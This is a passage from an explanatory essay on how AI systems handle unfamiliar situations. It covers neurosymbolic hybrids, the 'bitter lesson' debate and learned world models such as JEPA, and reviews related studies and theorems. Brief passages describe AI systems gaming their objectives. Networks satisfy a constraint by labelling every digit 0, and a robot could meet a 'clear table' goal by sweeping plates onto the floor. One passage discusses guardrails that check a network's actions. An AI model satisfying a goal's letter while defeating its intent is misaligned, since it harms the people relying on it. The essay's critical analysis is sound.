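For example, a doctor might ask about a new drug for a group of patients barely covered in the model's training data. An agentic system would look up the drug, deal with the patient group separately and check the combined answer against the evidence. A model that searched the web before every answer would not count as agentic, because it never decides whether to search.

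The weak point is perception, because a system that doesn't detect that a question is unusual has no basis for selecting an unusual response. Wang and colleagues themselves stress that language models often fail silently, giving fluent, confident wrong answers. They reply that a system needs only some usable sign that it is handling the input badly, but robotaxis that drove into closed lanes apparently had no such sign, or didn't act on it.

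They also concede that tools bring new failures, because a search can return the wrong document and small errors can build up over many steps. These failures are at least easier to inspect than a mistake inside a network. They withdraw their earlier claim that the agentic approach includes everything that better training can do.

### Getting from a scene to the right symbols

Even a perfect rule gives the wrong answer if it receives the wrong symbols. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) places this error at the boundary where the network's graded guesses become definite symbols. Up to that boundary, a hybrid has the same difficulty with unfamiliar scenes as any other network.

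In Waymo's freeway incidents, an explicit rule against entering a closed lane might have stopped the cars that drove in because they prioritised avoiding other hazards. It would not have helped the cars that failed to recognise the construction zone, because the rule applies only once the car has identified the lane as closed.

A shield is a component that blocks forbidden actions. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shield can enforce a rule that training only encourages, but that its guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the surroundings.

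A system can also give correct answers during training while attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues describe a car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". It learns from examples that show only whether it should have stopped. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, it still stops every time, so nothing in training corrects the label. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance applies its new rule correctly but mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, so it does not stop.

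An even simpler shortcut appears in a variant of the digit task, where the system receives three pictures of digits and is told only that the first two add up to the third. *Learning Symbolic Representations Through Joint GEnerative and DIscriminative Training* (2023) reports that networks trained on this constraint alone tend to call every digit 0. This satisfies the constraint, since 0 + 0 = 0, without the network learning anything about digits.

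As in CoinRun, several interpretations fit the training examples, and the system learns one that people didn't intend. Adding a rule removes some of the wrong interpretations but not all. Developers can remove more by labelling the intermediate symbols, for instance by marking the pedestrians in each picture. This labelling takes work and covers only the kinds of pedestrian in those pictures.

### The cost of exact reasoning

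Two handwritten 20-digit numbers have 10^40 possible readings, too many to check, since each of the 40 images could be any of ten digits. Adding them column by column takes much less computation, because each column has only 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, or 4,000 cases for the whole sum. But a general-purpose reasoner has to find this shortcut itself, and DeepProbLog timed out on numbers of this length. Many problems have no comparable structure to exploit.

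Marra and colleagues accept that exact calculation of this kind is extremely hard in the worst case, but reject the conclusion that symbolic methods can't handle large problems. Some methods set upper and lower limits on the probability and narrow the gap between them as time allows. Others train a network to estimate the result. Such estimates may be good enough for training, but they can weaken the guarantee that made the symbolic component attractive.

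Hybrids can also use less energy. Training Duggan and colleagues' whole hybrid, including the networks that move the arm, took about an eightieth of the energy of π0's extra training. Which approach uses less depends on how well the rules fit the problem.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues against building human knowledge into AI. It claims that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". According to the essay, adding human knowledge brings good results early but makes methods more complicated and less able to benefit from faster computers.

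Marcus replied in 2020 that Sutton's examples come from closed domains such as games, speech recognition and object labelling. Common sense is open-ended, and he saw little sign that more computing power would supply it. His main evidence, GPT-2, is now outdated. On hand-written knowledge, Sutton's lesson has held up better than Marcus's reply, because language models trained by general methods on more data now solve research problems in physics and learn unfamiliar games, while nobody has built a successful successor to CYC.

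Sutton's lesson is a much weaker objection to a proof checker. Lean contains rules for judging a proof but no methods for finding one. Because it can reject bad attempts automatically, developers can benefit from using far more computing power to generate them. AlphaProof is therefore a hybrid that fits Sutton's lesson.

### Are language models with tools hybrids?

Marcus warned in 2020 that people may build hybrids without saying so. His example was OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm worked out the moves and neural networks controlled the fingers, but OpenAI's paper used "neural" 13 times and never used "symbolic". He proposed judging a system by whether its parts correspond to variables, instances, bindings and operations.

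By that test, a language model that writes and runs a program is a hybrid, because the programming language has all four. Marra and colleagues say that symbolic methods are already central to the most advanced models. Small models can use them too. In 2026, Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 with a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

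This supports Marcus's claim that AI needs symbolic machinery, an idea many researchers once resisted. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had called European investment in hybrids a "huge mistake". But the systems that succeeded carry out only the first part of Marcus's programme. They don't start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality, and their everyday knowledge comes from training on text, images and practice tasks. The model also decides what program to write, which depends on its own ability to generalise. GPT-5.4 could run and revise its Befunge-98 programs but still failed most of the exercises.

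It is harder to say whether networks need an external symbolic component. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has bet that deep learning can achieve something like symbolic computation by very different means. A small transformer that learned to look up variables in short programs suggests that this is possible. Marcus has said that if a successful network turned out to contain variables and operations, he would count that as a victory for both sides, and that if it contained neither, symbol manipulation would have lost. That is a fair test in principle, but nobody has mapped a large model well enough to apply it. Until somebody does, the term "hybrid" is informative only for systems where people can identify the explicit rule and the answers that depended on it.

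Trustworthiness depends more on how much of the answer the symbolic rule covers. Lean checks an entire mathematical proof, so a user who has confirmed that the formal statement matches what they meant can ignore how the model found the proof. A robot's planner guarantees only that its plan will work if the cameras located the blocks correctly and the arm carries out its commands. When a language model uses a calculator to prepare a tax return, the guarantee covers only the arithmetic, not the choice of which expenses to include.

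## Do world models fix it?

Duggan and colleagues' hybrid robot could plan its moves only after people had labelled the steps in its demonstrations. A world model would learn from raw experience to predict what each possible action will do in a given situation. Supporters hope this will let a system handle situations for which it has no practised response. A car that had never come across an overturned trailer could predict that driving on would end in a collision and that braking would not, and so brake.

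The idea of a world model is older than AI research. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry small models of reality in their heads and use them to try out actions in advance, according to 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares the AI version to a "computational snow globe".

### Encode, predict, search

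LeCun's 2022 proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a small JEPA with 15 million parameters. The model learns from recordings of camera images and actions, without rewards or labels. One test task is to push a T-shaped block into a target position.

The system has two networks. An encoder turns the image at time t into a short list of numbers, z_t. A predictor takes z_t and the next action and outputs ẑ_(t+1), its prediction of the code for the next image. Training minimises

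‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted code and the actual one. If it were used alone, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every image the same code, which would be useless. The second term prevents this by pushing the codes Z towards a Gaussian distribution, which keeps them spread out. The number λ sets how much the second term counts.

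Nothing in this formula requires the model to redraw the image, so the codes can leave out details such as the grain of the table. To reach a goal, the system then plans as follows:

1. It encodes the current image and a picture of the goal.
2. It generates many random sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, it applies the predictor repeatedly to estimate the final code.
4. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between that code and the goal's code.
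5. It keeps the best sequences, generates new ones near them and repeats the process.
6. It carries out the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan.

The system has learned what pushing does, so it can search for pushes that produce the result the user wants without having practised that goal. It needs to look again after a few actions because prediction errors build up over a long sequence.

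The search also tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 candidate plans would work, and the model correctly predicts success for all 5 but wrongly predicts it for 1% of the other 995. Two thirds of the roughly 15 plans predicted to succeed will then fail, even though 99% of the model's predictions are correct. The share of wrong predictions is likely to be higher in unfamiliar surroundings.

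### Generating the whole scene

Other developers train models to generate what a camera would record. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates interactive scenes, such as a snowy mountain at dusk. A user can walk around in them for several minutes and make it rain. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) works with text, images, video and 3D, and can generate up to a minute of video. Robots can practise in such scenes, much as Waymo's cars do on simulated roads.

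LeCun objects that much of what a camera records is unpredictable. When a glass falls off a table, nobody can predict where each splinter will land, but a child can predict that the glass will break. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), says in a statement reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) that generative approaches don't work well on such data. AMI wants its models to ignore the unpredictable details.

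Danijar Hafner, who led DeepMind's Dreamer 4 project, told the article's interviewer that JEPA may compress reality too much. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practised inside its own predictions until it could mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a landscape the game generates anew each time. Hafner says that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space, so its approach is closer to JEPA's than the debate suggests.

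Leaving out details is also risky if the system will later face new tasks. A film of water on the floor doesn't matter to a robot that pushes blocks on a table, but it matters to one that has to cross the room. According to 蒋, Randall Balestriero, who co-wrote *LeWorldModel*, thinks the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information is useful.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives a partial mathematical answer for a closely related training method. It proves that a linear formula can recover the hidden variables behind the images, such as an object's position, from the model's codes if and only if those variables are Gaussian. Many important variables, such as whether a door is open, are not Gaussian. A model may still be useful in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

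### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI. The company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it had no product by early June. In September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

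Much of the published evidence for AMI's approach therefore comes from outside AMI. *LeWorldModel* came from several universities and a Samsung laboratory, and the best-known robot results came from Meta. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their codes. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

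The researchers tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. Without further training, the arms picked up objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. This is good evidence of generalisation to new rooms and objects. But the tasks were short, people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, and the team had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well.

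Pascale Fung, a co-founder of AMI, argued at a conference in July 2026 that JEPA models are smaller, faster and more robust to noise than generative ones. 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reproduces the talk. On IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics, people were almost perfect, generative models scored 55.6% or less, and JEPA models did better than general-purpose models but worse than people. Fung's other comparisons included models as old as GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about the best language models of late 2026.

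LeCun also makes a claim about the safety of JEPA systems with goals. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This holds only for the goal as the system represents it. A robot whose goal is a picture of a clear table could achieve it by sweeping the plates onto the floor, if the picture doesn't show the floor. And if the encoder never learned to distinguish two things that always occurred together in training, like CoinRun's coin and wall, the planner may pursue the wrong one.

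### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems support the idea that an AI system needs a world model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a very wide range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which things affect which.

Suppose a siren and a warning lamp in a factory always come on together. An agent can predict both without knowing whether the lamp triggers the siren or the siren triggers the lamp. But to predict whether the siren will still sound if somebody disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know which triggers which. An agent that decides well after every such change must have this causal information, and an observer could work it out from the agent's decisions.

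The theorem assumes that the agent has enough information about each shift to adapt, that no single decision is best under every shift, and that the decision doesn't change the conditions on which its success depends. If the agent is always optimal, its decisions determine the relevant causal model exactly. If it falls slightly short, the error in the recovered model grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem also requires the range of shifts to include deliberate changes to individual variables. The real-world shifts that Nastl and Hardt studied were much milder, which may be why their models did well without being restricted to causal features.

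*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers new goals instead of new conditions. Its agent can fully observe its environment, which has a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other and always has at least two possible actions. The probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the permitted failure rate.

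The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose a worn key opens a lock 30% of the time. The observer asks the agent to try the key 100 times and lets it choose its goal, either opening the lock at most k times or opening it more than k times. A competent agent should choose "more than" if k is 10 and "at most" if k is 50. Its choice switches when k is near 30, so the observer can estimate the probability without looking inside the agent.

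The estimate improves as the goals get longer. With δ at 10% and goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error for a 50% probability is at most about 7.5 percentage points under the formula. For an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, the limit is about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so an agent can satisfy the theorem without learning that the outcome is possible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent need not learn some rare transitions. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the long tail of rare events, where Marcus says the danger lies.

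Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. They also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model, because it can choose optimally without encoding anything about these probabilities.

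### Necessary doesn't mean built in

Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build world models explicitly, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. An explicit model is also easier to plan with and inspect. These are sensible practical arguments, but the theorem applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however its developers trained it. A language-model agent that became that competent through trial and error would also contain a world model, even without a separate component for it.

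The theorem also doesn't imply that a system with an accurate world model will plan well. Anyone who can find the way between any two addresses in London must know the streets, but owning a map doesn't make somebody a good navigator. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

Their probabilities are also fixed, which rules out distribution shifts. Only the 2024 theorem covers those. Together, the two results imply that coping with new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The siren and lamp, for example, pose no problem until somebody disconnects one. Richens and colleagues conclude that when an accurate model can't be learned in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while in use. This is close to Sutton and Javed's argument about a world too big to store.

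### Learned models fail on unfamiliar cases too

A world model is fitted to examples, so it too can fail outside its training distribution. Kang and colleagues showed this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained video generators to continue clips from the first few frames, using simulated videos of simple objects that moved steadily, collided or flew in an arc. The simulator followed exact physical laws, so they could measure every error.

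The generators were almost perfect at speeds and sizes within the training range. Their errors were far larger outside that range, and neither more data nor bigger models fixed this. They did better on new combinations of familiar objects, and improved as the training data included more combinations. The networks trained to copy numbers showed the same split between new combinations and new values.

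Some of the mistakes show what the generators had learned instead of physical laws. A generator trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse. When colour and shape had always gone together in training, an object with a new combination tended to keep its colour and change its shape. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the closest training example, and that colour counts most in deciding which is closest, followed by size, speed and shape. The models were trained only on simple simulations, so the study doesn't establish how a system trained on a wide variety of video would behave.

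*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) reports a similar weakness in transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell to 67%. A map reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. Models trained on random routes handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because their training data covered more kinds of place, approached from more directions.

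Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. There is no reason to expect a model that predicts orbits without that law to work for an unfamiliar body such as Halley's comet. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *stable-worldmodel* that a model can fit trajectories accurately without recovering the laws that produced them.

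### The newer tests

LeCun co-authored *stable-worldmodel*, a platform for testing such failures. It lets researchers change the colour, shape, mass or friction of objects in a simulation and measure whether a model can still plan. Maes and colleagues found that planning success dropped sharply even under mild shifts.

JEPA models should have an advantage when only irrelevant details change, because they are meant to ignore such details. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) tested this on *LeWorldModel*'s design and found that irrelevant visual changes could make its planning substantially worse, although the objects moved exactly as before. The training objective doesn't specify which details to leave out. If the background never changes in training, a representation that depends on it doesn't increase the training loss.

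Models trained on much more video do better. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared encoders in a simulated robot environment, using the same kind of predictor and planner for each. With clear images, the V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 encoders succeeded in nearly every attempt. With corrupted or partly covered images, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts, while an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels succeeded in one and another non-JEPA encoder in 12. On a task held out of training, the V-JEPA models kept about nine tenths of their usual success rate.

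These results favour LeCun's choice of training target over the alternatives tested. But the best model's success rate still fell from nearly 100% to 46% when image quality was poor, which would be unacceptable in a car. The contrast with *LeWorldModel* suggests that breadth of training matters as well as architecture, though the experiments differ in too many ways to separate the effects.

Unlike most systems that face a shift, a world model can compare its prediction with the next image after every action, which gives it a correction without human labels. *AdaJEPA* (2026) uses this to adjust the model during use. In one maze, a frozen model mispredicted its movements after the physics changed and failed to reach the goal, while the adjusted model recovered.

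*LeMémoire* (2026) gives the predictor a memory of what happened after earlier actions, without changing the network's weights. The paper tests this method under 82 conditions, with changes to friction, inertia, delays and the meaning of commands. The memory worked better than retraining during use when the changes went beyond the training range or came in combination. Both methods learn during use, so they help only where the system's first few predictions can be wrong without serious harm.

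The same comparison can warn of unfamiliar situations, because a large difference between the predicted and actual next image means something unexpected has happened. *LeWorldModel* reports that such prediction errors reliably identify physically impossible events in its tests. For trustworthiness, this could matter more than better planning, because a robot that detects its own error can stop. But the error appears only after the action, so a car that relied on it would not detect that floodwater was too deep until it had driven in.

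### A term that covers too much

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that people use "world model" for everything current AI lacks. 蒋 reports that she worries the industry will apply the term to whatever separates today's systems from AGI. World Labs' Marble generates 3D scenes and Genie 3 simulates something like a video game, but neither is a mechanism inside an agent for predicting the results of the agent's own decisions.

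Marcus uses "world model" for what he earlier called a cognitive model, as Worden (2026) notes in *AI and World Models*. An up-to-date list of the books on a shelf could qualify, although it contains no predictions. LeCun and Marcus can therefore agree that AI needs world models while recommending quite different systems.

Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a more useful approach from the MIT professor Jacob Andreas, who ranks models by the questions we can answer with them. A look-up table gives only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and a clockwork model also shows where the planets will be next month. Only a simulator can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Handling unfamiliar situations often requires answers to hypothetical questions like this.

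Some networks similar to language models have got part of the way up this scale. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) discusses a transformer trained on 20 million sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. Researchers could still use a very simple classifier to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with 99.5% accuracy. When they altered that activity, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match.

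A later study suggested that the network tracked the board with many local rules, each covering a few squares, and that some of them contradicted each other. Together they nearly always gave the right answer on the usual board. Mitchell doubts that these rules would adapt easily to a ten-by-ten board. So a network's world model can be accurate enough for its training tasks and still fail when the world changes, as happened with the taxi routes.

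Nwadike and colleagues question whether every kind of reasoning needs a world model. They argue that requiring one confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles have explicit rules and don't depend on experience of physical objects. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, didn't require it to predict physical events such as a glass breaking. One could reply that the rules of mathematics are themselves a model of a small world, but then a mathematical system needs no new component to acquire a world model.

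The ARC games fall between these cases, because players have to discover the rules. GPT-6 Astra's notes on how each game worked served much of the purpose of a world model, although they were symbols a language model wrote while playing. This is evidence against the view that AI needs a JEPA to plan in an unfamiliar setting, at least in a simple grid that doesn't change between moves.

### Predicting people

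Most experiments on learned world models involve objects, but many consequences that matter to an AI system's users involve people. Worden considers using a world model as a guardrail that checks a neural network's proposed actions and blocks harmful ones. Such a model would have to predict how people will react. A model of physics could predict that a robot will break a cup, but not that a customer will insist on a price that a small firm's email agent quoted by mistake.

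Worden also argues for building the guardrail from symbolic components or conventional software, so that engineers can prove properties of it. A neural world model would need its own guardrail, because it could mispredict the cases it was meant to catch. But a symbolic model of society would face the difficulty that held back CYC, since somebody would have to find and write down the rules by which people behave.
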